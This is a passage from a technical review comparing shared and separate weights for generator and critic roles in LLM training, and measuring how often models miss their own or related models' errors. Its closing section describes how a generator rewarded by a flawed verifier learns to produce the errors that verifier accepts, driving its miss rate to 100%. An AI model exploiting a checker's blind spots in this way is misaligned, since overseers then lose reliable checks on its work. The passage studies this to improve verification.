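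These gradients come from cooperating roles, but the result has some bearing on opposed ones. Reversing a role's reward reverses its advantages and therefore its gradient, which changes the sign of the cosine but not its size. If the evaluator were rewarded for wrong final answers instead of right ones, the gradients at these same points would still be almost perpendicular. Further training with the reversed reward would move the weights, though, and the angle might then change.

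### Could such small cosines matter?

Two random directions in a space of $n$ weights typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in magnitude, or 0.0003 for an adapter with ten million weights. Real gradients are concentrated in far fewer directions, so the cosine expected by chance is larger. It would be better to estimate it from the data, for example by shuffling the rewards within each role and recomputing the cosines. Even then, a cosine of −0.01 could be highly statistically significant and still reduce each role's progress by only 1% when the two roles' gradients are equally long.

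However, this calculation probably understates the effect over a long run, because a gradient from a single batch is mostly noise. Suppose the part that persists across batches makes up a tenth of each gradient's length, and the two roles' persistent parts point in exactly opposite directions. If the noise in the two gradients is unrelated, the measured cosine would be only −0.01. Over hundreds of steps the noise would largely average out while the opposed parts kept cancelling, so the roles could interfere seriously even if the cosine in a single batch is near zero.

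Conflict can also grow as training goes on. Separate networks can each improve until their own average gradient is zero. A shared network stops moving once $g + c = 0$, even though each role might still be able to improve if the other's gradient didn't cancel its own. Early in training, both roles may benefit from the same general improvements, so sharing could help at first and hurt later.

The measurements do clearly show an imbalance in gradient length. In the 1.7B voting system, the aggregator made only a quarter of the calls but accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient length on maths. The training code averages the loss over the tokens in each output, and the aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens, compared with 2,241 for the voters'. If the gradients are perpendicular and each step has a fixed length, a shared step moves the weights only 11% to 30% as far in the voters' direction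 as a step for the voters alone would. These percentages are rough because the optimizer rescales each weight separately, but they show how one role can slow another down without pushing it in the wrong direction.

### One adapter or one per role

Zeng and colleagues also compared a shared adapter with separate adapters for each role. They trained the adapters on maths and code, using frozen Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Besides the evaluator loop and the voting system, they tested a system in which an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer writes the final answer. Separate adapters reached a higher peak score in 16 of the 18 pairs of runs, although several of the gaps were under two points, which Zeng and colleagues treat as ties.

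The evaluator loop is the closest of the three to a generator and critic. Its accuracy on 1,412 maths problems was as follows.

| Version of the evaluator loop | 0.6B (%) | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model in both roles | 11.3 | 28.7 | 48.2 |
| Model trained only to answer, then used in both roles | 32.8 | 48.4 | 71.9 |
| One adapter trained in both roles | 29.5 | 50.5 | 65.8 |
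| Separate adapters, both trained | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |

Separate adapters scored seven to ten points higher than the shared one. At 0.6B and 4B, training the shared adapter in both roles was even worse than training it only to answer questions and then also using it as an evaluator. This is consistent with interference and resembles the Tool-R0 result, where training the proposer seems to have harmed the solver when the two shared weights.

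But the evaluators learned very little about finding mistakes. On maths, they mainly learned to reject answers that hit the limit of 5,120 tokens per response before finishing. At the last 1.7B checkpoint, the evaluator with its own adapter rejected only 2 of 99 finished wrong answers, so it would probably have accepted the solution with the missing minus sign. The shared 4B evaluator rejected about 57% of finished answers, whether they were wrong (115 of 200) or right (474 of 836).

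The loop lost much of its advantage when Zeng and colleagues let the model trained only to answer write up to 15,360 tokens in one response. That model then scored 34.6%, 56.4% and 76.3% at the three sizes. The experiment is good evidence that separate adapters learn to work together in this way better, but it's weaker evidence about judging whether a solution is right.

On code, separate adapters beat the shared adapter by 2.1 points at 0.6B parameters and by 6.5 at 1.7B. At 4B, the shared adapter led by 7.8 points, but the run with separate adapters had ended early. At the last point where the two could be compared fairly, the gap was only 1.8 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

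### Is the problem the angle or the balance?

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the imbalance by multiplying each role's loss by the average length of its outputs, which gave the voters more influence over the shared adapter. The reweighted adapter took 136 steps to reach 90% of the improvement used for comparison, compared with 281 for the ordinary shared adapter. Separate adapters took 109 steps on a similar measure. So most of the difference in speed came from the imbalance between the roles, and reweighting could fix it without separate adapters.

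The voters' own answers improved less. Reweighting closed 56% of the gap between shared and separate voters early in training and 43% at the peak. Interference may explain the rest of the gap, but the separate adapters also had twice as many trainable weights in total, which could explain some of it.

Faster training also caused both the reweighted adapter and the separate adapters to lose accuracy after about 190 steps, while the ordinary shared adapter kept improving slowly.

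| Voting on maths, 1.7B | Highest accuracy (%) | Accuracy at the last check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 48.6 (step 400) | 47.7 (step 450) |
| Shared adapter, reweighted | 49.2 (step 190) | 34.7 (step 300) |
| Separate adapters | 50.9 (step 190) | 40.7 (step 300) |
| Separate adapters, fewer voter updates | 60.9 (step 470) | 58.9 (step 500) |

At step 300, the shared adapter was almost six points ahead of the standard separate ones, so comparing only the final checkpoints would have suggested that sharing was better. But the separate adapters had fallen from an earlier peak, largely because the voters' adapter was updated three times on every batch, once for each voter. When Zeng and colleagues merged these updates into one, accuracy kept rising past the old peak, and the small drop at the end was within the range of chance.

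The merged version was about 12 points better than the best shared run. However, the shared adapter made four updates per batch, and the researchers didn't test a version that merged those updates too, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from separating the roles. They also trained each version only once, and chose each peak using the same problems they report it on.

### Coders and testers, reasoners and tool users

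*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared one shared model with a separate model for each role, using Qwen3 at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. For coding, one role writes a program and the other writes tests for it. For maths, one role reasons in words and the other uses a code interpreter. In both cases, the roles exchange their work until they agree, for up to four turns.

These roles cooperate too. Each earns a team reward plus a reward for its own part of the task. The tester's own reward depends on whether a known correct program passes its tests, so it can't gain by inventing faults. Every version started from the same base model.

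| Benchmark | 1.7B, shared (%) | 1.7B, separate (%) | 8B, shared (%) | 8B, separate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the roles are. Writing programs and writing tests are quite different, so separate models can specialise. The tool user in maths also has to reason, so it benefits from training on the reasoner's examples. The 1.7B results mostly fit this explanation. Separate models scored higher on all three coding benchmarks, by 2.4 points on average (the 3.05 reported in the paper matches the average for LiveCodeBench and CodeContests alone). On maths, they scored 2.1 points lower on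 average.

The 8B results don't fit this pattern, because the two maths roles are just as similar at that size, yet separate models scored 3.9 points higher on average in maths and only 1.2 points higher in coding. All of the maths gain came from the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each, so the seven-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems. It's safer to say that neither set of maths results shows a reliable difference.

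Zhao and colleagues trained two separate 1.7B models for different roles in a route-planning task. Accuracy fell from 96% to 6% when the models swapped roles, which shows how different the roles can become. Yet a single shared model with two role prompts also solved 96% of the routes. One set of weights could therefore support two very different behaviours with little or no loss of accuracy, at least on a task where both versions scored close to 100%.

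### A searcher and a generator

Sharing weights looked better at first and worse later in a study of question answering. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a searcher to find Wikipedia passages and a generator to answer questions from them. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly when the passages contain enough information and for abstaining when they don't. The searcher earns a reward when the passages contain enough information and the generator doesn't abstain.

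This makes the generator a kind of critic of the searcher. The two still mostly cooperate, because an outside check decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the generator can't gain by rejecting good evidence.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with either one shared adapter or a separate adapter for each role. They gave the shared adapter a rank of 64 and each separate one a rank of 32, so the total number of trainable weights was the same. The shared adapter was slightly more accurate on the training questions early on, but the separate adapters then overtook it, and their lead kept growing. They also did better overall in the final tests.

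A growing conflict between the gradients would produce this pattern. Park and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that sharing first helps the roles learn from each other and later stops them from specialising. But the two setups also used different learning rates. The shared adapter used $10^{-5}$ for both roles, while the separate adapters used $10^{-5}$ for the generator and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the searcher. The researchers chose the lower rate to keep training stable.

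The searcher may therefore have done better because its learning rate was lower. Separate adapters have the advantage of allowing a different rate for each role, but that isn't evidence that the gradients conflict. A shared run with a smaller weight on the searcher's loss would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The table combines these results with the comparisons from earlier sections. A positive number means separate weights did better. For Self-RedTeam and ABS, the number is the reduction in harmful responses on WildJailbreak. For the other comparisons, it is the gain in accuracy at the reported peak or final score.

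| Roles | Relation | What the comparison changed | Model size | Advantage of separate weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic (RARO) | Compete | One full model or two | 1.5B | −1.9 |
| Attacker and defender (Self-RedTeam and ABS) | Compete | One full model or two adapters | 3B, 7B, 14B | +16.4, −3.0, −4.5 |
| Proposer and solver in maths (PasoDoble) | Mostly compete | One model or two copies | 1.7B | +3.2 |
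| Proposer and solver in tool use (Tool-R0) | Partly compete | One model or two copies | 1.5B | +17.4 |
| Generator and evaluator, maths | Cooperate | One adapter or two | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | +10.1, +7.1, +9.4 |
| Generator and evaluator, code | Cooperate | One adapter or two | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | +2.1, +6.5, −7.8 |
| Voters and aggregator, maths | Cooperate | One adapter or two | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | +0.3, +4.4, +8.8 |
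| Voters and aggregator, code | Cooperate | One adapter or two | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | +1.4, +2.2, +2.5 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer, maths | Cooperate | One adapter or three | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | +4.5, +3.1, −1.7 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer, code | Cooperate | One adapter or three | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | +1.3, +2.8, +2.3 |
| Coder and tester | Cooperate | One model or two | 1.7B, 8B | +2.4, +1.2 |
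| Reasoner and tool user | Cooperate | One model or two | 1.7B, 8B | −2.1, +3.9 |
| Searcher and generator | Mostly cooperate | One adapter or two | 8B | Negative early, positive later |

Opposed rewards don't explain which pairs do better with separate weights. One competing pair gained the most from separate weights, but another, RARO, did slightly better with shared weights. Some cooperating pairs did much better with separate weights even though both roles earned the same reward. RARO is the only generator-critic pair in the table with opposed rewards, and the gap between its shared and separate results is about one standard error.

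Task similarity probably matters, but it doesn't predict the results well. It fits the results of Tool-R0, where the two jobs are very different, and RARO, where they overlap. But the reasoner and tool user did better with shared weights in a smaller model and with separate weights in a larger one. The two route-planning roles also shared a model successfully, even though they had to behave too differently to replace each other.

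The length of training can change which arrangement looks better, though not always in the same direction. The searcher and generator did better with shared weights early on and separate weights later. In the voting system, separate adapters led early and then fell behind, but they kept their lead once Zeng and colleagues merged the voters' updates. The late decline therefore reflects the update schedule more than sharing. Comparisons that stop early could well miss interference that develops slowly.

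The balance between the roles is the explanation with the best experimental support, because reweighting the loss more than doubled the shared voting system's speed without changing the model, the data or the rewards. Balance may also help explain why sharing worked in RARO, whose developers chose each role's weight. Some of the advantages in the table may shrink with similar tuning.

Interference might also depend on whether the developers trained adapters or whole models. An adapter has far fewer trainable weights, so two roles could start competing for them sooner. Most of the adapter comparisons favour separation, but several also gave the separate version more trainable weights, and Park and colleagues, who kept the total equal, used different learning rates. The whole-model results range from a small advantage for sharing to a 17-point advantage for separation, so training the whole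 model doesn't reliably prevent interference.

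## Do generator and critic miss the same errors?

Shared weights can cause trouble even when the two roles' gradients never conflict. A critic with the generator's weights may also have the generator's gaps, and would then accept the very mistakes it most needs to catch. The shared-failure rate measures this:

$$P(\text{shared failure}) = P(\text{generator wrong}) \times P(\text{critic accepts} \mid \text{generator wrong})$$

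Suppose the generator gets 20% of tasks wrong and an unrelated critic accepts 30% of its wrong answers, so the shared-failure rate is 6%. Now suppose the generator checks its own work. It also accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers, but its odds of accepting a wrong answer are four times as high when the answer is its own. Those odds rise from 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 1.71, which is a 63% chance of acceptance. The shared-failure rate rises to 12.6%.

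This extra leniency towards a model's own mistakes is the own-error effect. When it is this large, even a much weaker outside critic can let fewer errors through than self-checking, as long as it accepts less than 63% of the generator's wrong answers.

That break-even point ignores the right answers that a critic rejects. Suppose the self-checking model accepts 95% of right answers, while a weaker outside critic accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The outside critic has the lower shared-failure rate, at 10%. But it also rejects right answers on 24% of all tasks, compared with 4% for self-checking. If the system returns only accepted answers, the odds that a returned answer is right are

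$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The returned answers are right 85.7% of the time under self-checking and 84.8% of the time under the outside critic. The outside critic is therefore a slightly worse filter, even though it catches more errors.

### Models judging their own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the own-error effect in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five datasets. The researchers kept the 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, with the same prompt and a fresh context each time. They did not tell the judging model which model had written the answer.

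Some models accept almost anything, and some write mistakes that are easy to believe. To allow for both, Jin and colleagues fitted a regression of roughly this form:

$$\log \text{odds}(V \text{ accepts}) = a_V + b_G + s_V\,[V = G] + \text{terms for the dataset and question}$$

Here $a_V$ is the general leniency of critic $V$, and $b_G$ is how easily generator $G$'s mistakes pass. The term $s_V$ applies only when the critic and generator are the same model, so the odds that a model accepts a mistake are multiplied by $e^{s_V}$ when the mistake is its own. The six values of this factor ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, all clearly above 1.

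A model might prefer its own answers whether or not they are correct. To test this, the researchers had the six models judge another 1,200 answers, half of them correct.

| Model | Odds ratio for own mistakes | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
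| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

The effect looks smaller in percentage points than in odds. MedGemma has by far the largest odds ratio, but in the second test it accepted its own wrong answers only 13 points more often than other models' wrong answers. One reason is that odds ratios magnify differences between high rates. Going from 70% to 90% nearly quadruples the odds, and these models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. The average gap in the second test was about 18 points, and adding that to the 30% in the example would raise the shared-failure rate from 6% to about 9.5%.

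The models also accepted their own right answers about 10 points more often, so more than half of the effect could be a general tendency to accept their own answers. The remaining difference of 7 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 12. It varied widely between models and was reversed for Phi-4.

### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

Jin and colleagues mention shared blind spots and a familiar answer style as possible causes. One of their experiments points towards blind spots. They hid 1,503 wrong answers and asked the same model to solve each problem again. It gave the right answer only 8% of the time, and in 76% of cases it repeated the old error or gave an answer compatible with it.

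Much of the problem would therefore remain even if the critic never saw the generator's answer. Jin and colleagues also tested this with a check that accepts an answer only if the same model reaches it again independently. The check accepted about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for ordinary self-checking in the same comparison.

Self-checking also failed when the researchers used it to guide corrections. Over five rounds of checking and revising, the models' average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the critic had approved them.

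Medical images are an unusually hard case for a critic. Five models that Jin and colleagues compared accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. A critic can check $x = -3$ by putting it back into the equation, but it has no similar way to check whether a scan shows a fracture. These effects may therefore differ in size for maths or code.

### Checking within and across families

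In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on a wider range of tasks, using nine benchmarks that included school maths, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and factual questions. Each model solved problems and judged its own solutions, those of different-sized models in its family, and those of models from other families.

The study measured a critic's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example at the start of this section, the gain is 5.7 points for self-checking and 4.8 for the outside critic. To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, the study had 12 models generate answers until a critic accepted one, with up to ten attempts. Generator-critic pairs with a larger verifier gain did improve more.

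Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

However, part of the difference in gain comes from which generator each critic judged. A critic that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones gains 5 points with a generator that is right 90% of the time, and 20 points with one that is right 40% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is in the first situation, while its average across families includes many weaker generators, which have more room to improve.

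*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 critics and found that stronger generators' errors were harder to detect. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which gave the critic an easy reason to reject the answer. The regression in Jin and colleagues' medical study accounts for such differences, but Lu and colleagues' averages don't, so the medical study is better evidence that the own-error effect exists. Lu and colleagues show that a similar pattern appears in many kinds of text task.

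Lu and colleagues also tested whether critics are more lenient toward generators that resemble them. They converted each model's solutions into vectors and measured how close two models' vectors were. In 132 pairs of different models, critics accepted more wrong answers from similar generators, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but within a family the gains were too small to show a clear trend. These are only correlations, and two models may write similar solutions because they are about equally good.

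### When the critic has already looked

Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the models already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. By the time Qwen3 finishes an answer, it has usually checked its work at least once, so another check is unlikely to find any remaining error.

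Repeated checks help less when the critic finds some mistakes harder to catch than others. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this much as Eckhardt and Lee modelled program failures, giving each wrong answer its own probability $\alpha$ of passing the critic. The chance that a wrong answer passes $k$ checks is then $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 for every mistake, only 2.7% of mistakes pass three checks. Suppose instead that the critic never catches a fifth of the mistakes ($\alpha = 1$) and the rest have $\alpha = 0.125$. It still accepts 30% of mistakes on the first check, but just over 20% pass all three. Further checks would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones the critic never catches.

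An average miss rate can't distinguish these two critics, so a developer who plans to ask the same model several times should find out which errors it misses every time. Adding another critic that misses different errors would help much more in the second case.

### A more capable critic or a more independent one

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much a critic's ability matters by pairing models of different sizes from one family. The generator wrote 128 answers to each school maths problem, and the critic gave each answer a probability of being correct. The researchers then kept the higher-scoring answers and measured how much accuracy improved. The table shows these gains in percentage points for Qwen2 base models.

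| Generator | 0.5B critic | 1.5B critic | 7B critic | 72B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Larger critics usually helped more, and larger generators were harder to improve. With the 72B generator, the two smallest critics made the results worse because they favoured wrong answers over right ones.

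The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows self-checking. The 7B model gained slightly less from checking itself than from the much smaller 1.5B critic, which might reflect the own-error effect. But when Song and colleagues asked the critics to write out their reasoning and give a score, the 7B model did slightly better with its own check (2.0 points, compared with 1.6). Within this family, the critic's size clearly mattered more than whether it had written the answers. The experiment didn't include critics from other families, so it can't show what greater independence would add.

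A more recent paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), does include outside models. It planted 150 errors in texts and compared ten ways of reviewing them. It scored each by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. The best outside reviewer, a GPT model, scored 32.3%, while a review without a second model scored 28.6%. This difference could easily be chance. A lightweight outside reviewer scored 24.0%, while basic self-review scored 27.1%.

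The two outside reviewers were 8.3 points apart, more than twice the gap between the better one and the review without a second model. That fits the idea that ability matters more than independence, although *When Does a Second Model Help?* doesn't claim to show this. Because the errors were planted, the comparison is also a poor test of the own-error effect.

### How often models agree on the wrong answer

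Another way to study shared blind spots is to give two models the same multiple-choice questions and see how often they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two public leaderboards, one with answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions and the other with answers from 349 models to about 12,000. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

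On the first leaderboard, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Comparing against random choice can somewhat overstate shared errors, because models tend to favour certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore shuffled each model's wrong answers between questions, which keeps these preferences but removes any link between the models. It still found signs of shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, and both gave those answers with high confidence. But it had only 46 questions and calls the result exploratory.

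Kim and colleagues also tested which pairs of models agree most. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Accuracy independently raised agreement too. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points on the larger leaderboard and by 13.5 on the other, where sharing a developer added only 2.2. Two accurate models from different companies may therefore be less independent than the person choosing them expects.

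*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its similarity measure adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so it can detect similarity even when the models' final choices differ.

Errors in the benchmarks could explain some of this. If a question's official answer is wrong, two excellent models will both give the correct answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

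### Newer models and newer judges

Studies from 2026 suggest that a different developer's name still guarantees little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had several models judge which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. With an average correlation of 0.44 among all six leading judges, a vote among them reduces random error only about as much as 1.9 independent judges would:

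$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{6}{1 + 5 \times 0.44} \approx 1.9$$

The correlation between the errors of a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. This isn't necessarily a reason to combine the two kinds, because the leading judges were also more accurate, and a gap in accuracy limits how high the correlation can be. If one judge is wrong on 10% of pairs and another on 30%, the correlation can't exceed 0.51, even if the second judge is wrong on every pair the first gets wrong. On a second benchmark, where the leading models were only slightly more accurate, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges still had more errors in common than the open-weight judges did, while the Gemini judges had about as many.

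Even models of different types may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. All the judges may have read the instructions too literally, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The data don't show which explanation is right.

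*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. A critic that could recognise a good legal argument might pick out that answer even when most of the models were wrong.

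### Agreement is different from failure to detect

The rate at which a critic accepts mistakes is easy to calculate if it accepts only answers that match its own, though critics can judge in other ways. Let $e$ be the chance that the critic also gets a question wrong when the generator does, and $a$ the chance that they then give the same answer. The critic accepts the generator's mistake with probability $e \times a$. If $e$ is 50%, it accepts 30% of mistakes at an agreement rate of 60%, and about 17% at the 33% rate expected by chance.

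Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of critic by using one model's answers to mark other models. The critic overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as right. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

A critic that actually checks the work can do better than this. In the algebra example, it might drop the same minus sign as the generator if it solved the equation itself, but still reject x = −3 after substituting it back.

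Each model answers without seeing the other's work, so agreement rates also don't measure the risk that a persuasive solution convinces a critic that could have solved the problem itself.

How well agreement predicts shared failure therefore depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that critics helped more with maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with questions of fact. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check even if it was hard to solve, but a critic that can't look up a country's capital can only check the answer against what it learned in training. If two models learned the same wrong fact, they will probably also fail to correct each other.

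### What is known about copies of one base

None of these experiments isolates a critic that started from the generator's weights and was then trained separately. This is a serious gap, because developers often build a generator and critic this way.

In Kim and colleagues' data, a Llama model that can read images agreed with a text-only Llama model on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with an average of 60%. The image model appears to be built on the text model, so the extra training seems to have changed very little about which mistakes it made. But neither model was trained as a critic, and training on images may have barely affected the image model's text skills.

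Lu and colleagues count their four DeepSeek models as a separate family, although all four are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Their study therefore treats many pairs of a Qwen2.5 critic and one of these models as checks "across families", despite their closely related origins. If these pairs performed like other pairs across families, heavy separate training would seem to be enough to give copies different blind spots. If they performed more like pairs within a family, the benefit of truly different families would be larger than the published averages suggest.

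A direct test would compare three critics of the same generator: the generator itself, a separately trained copy and a model from another family. Researchers would first match the critics on how many of an unrelated model's errors they catch. Any difference in how many of the generator's own errors they catch would then reflect how closely each critic is related to the generator. Researchers would need to repeat the test during training, since the overlap between the errors the generator and critic miss can change.

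### Different checks from the same weights

A developer can also make the critic's errors differ from the generator's without adding a model, most simply by changing what the critic is asked to look for. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models find faults planted in a chain of reasoning, such as a missing premise. The critic found 31% of the missing premises with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for. The list did not increase false rejections, since the critic wrongly rejected 20% of sound reasoning with either prompt.

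With a third prompt, which asked only about missing premises, the critic found 90% of them but also rejected half of the sound reasoning. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and all its mistakes are missing premises. With the list of error types, the critic accepts 68% of answers, and 94% of those are right. With the narrower prompt, it accepts only 42%, and 95% are right. A developer who can easily generate more answers might accept that many rejections for the small improvement.

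Using several kinds of check may help more than perfecting one. Song and colleagues compared checking answers by asking a model for a verdict, asking it for a written score, and running a tournament between answers. The same model picked noticeably different answers depending on the method, and combining methods improved the results.

Jin and colleagues' own remedy, MirageCheck, makes the model look for a specific piece of evidence. For example, the model might first say that a shadow is in the left lung, then say the right lung when it has to answer again without seeing its first answer. It then writes a neutral question that would settle the matter, such as which side the shadow is on, and answers only that question by looking at the image in a fresh context. The system keeps the first answer only if this observation supports it.

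This reduced the average acceptance of wrong answers from 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that acceptance of right answers also fell, from 84% to 62%. The check became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though part of the reduction came from accepting fewer answers of both kinds. It also stopped the loss of accuracy in the five-round revision test, where accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began.

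*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate method for program specifications, formal statements of what a program should do. In one task, the program must return the largest position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. One model's most common specification allowed −1 even when there was such a position. It appeared in 8 of 30 attempts and the correct one in 5, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

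One method has the model write the specification in two languages, which a program builds from pieces of the model's earlier attempts. The program cuts the pieces differently for each language so that the model can't copy the structure of one version into the other. A solver then tests whether the two versions mean the same thing, and the system accepts the specification only if they do. The system has no other check, so it accepts the specification if both versions contain the same error.

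The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash on two sets of programming tasks. When two specifications in the ordinary language were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25.2% of the time on the easier set and 10.1% on the harder one. For pairs from the two constructed languages, the rates were 21.9% and 5.7%. The same weights can therefore make less similar mistakes when they express an idea in different ways.

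The reduction on the easier set is small, and Dai and colleagues don't give error bars for it. The constructed languages also differ both from the ordinary one and from each other, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Comparing two attempts in the same constructed language would show how much of the benefit comes from using two different languages. Another test does support designing the pair carefully. When the researchers built each language from a separate half of the earlier attempts, without controlling how the two languages differed, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by a relative 15%.

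About 60% of the specifications accepted by the full method passed all the correctness tests on the easier set and 57% on the harder one, compared with 52% and 43% for voting. But the full method accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. Many of voting's extra answers must have been wrong, because the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones.

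Some shared errors remained. The method accepted a wrong specification in about 39% of the 216 tasks it failed. In most of these tasks, none of the earlier attempts that supplied the pieces for the languages had been correct. The mistakes in those attempts also tended to be less varied than in other tasks without a correct attempt. If a model consistently misunderstands what the user wants, it can express the same misunderstanding in both languages.

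## Does a separate critic stay independent when both are trained?

A generator and its critic can come to share more or fewer errors during training, even if they share no weights. A critic that trains on its generator's current mistakes should get better at finding them. But the generator also learns from the critic, because it is rewarded for whatever the critic accepts. If nothing outside the pair checks the critic's verdicts, both models can drift towards the same habits instead of towards correct answers, a process researchers call co-adaptation.

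### How two separate models can come to share an error

Suppose a generator solves 60% of its equations correctly, drops a minus sign in 10% and makes some other mistake in 30%. A separate critic catches the other mistakes but accepts the dropped signs, so it misses a quarter of the wrong answers. Training could then go as follows.

1. The correct solutions and those with a dropped sign earn 1, and the rest earn 0.
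2. The generator's update makes both accepted kinds more common. If they grow in proportion until the other mistakes disappear, 86% of solutions are correct and 14% have a dropped sign.
3. The critic's next training data come from this generator, so every wrong answer in them has a dropped sign.
4. If the critic's own earlier verdicts supply the labels, they mark these answers as correct, and training makes the critic more certain to accept them.

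By the third step, accuracy has risen from 60% to 86%, but the critic's miss rate has also risen, from 25% to 100%, even though its weights haven't changed. The outcome now depends on the labels. An outside checker would mark the dropped signs as wrong, which would give the critic plenty of examples of the error it had been missing.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the generator's half of this loop by building systematic errors into a verifier. In one test, the verifier accepted some wrong numbers close to the right answer, and training raised the share of wrong answers it accepted to nearly 100%. When it accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but the outcome was worse, so a low miss rate before training does not guarantee a good outcome. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that random verifier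 errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the generator can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or collapse.

The loop doesn't always make things worse. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a student learned from answers that a verifier with a blind spot had accepted. Its final error rate was 30%, compared with 33% for a student that didn't learn, because what it learned elsewhere carried over into the blind spot. Corrective labels reduced the rate to 25%, but only a checker that was always right reduced it to zero. A language model might not generalise as easily as the simulated student did.

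### A frozen critic goes out of date

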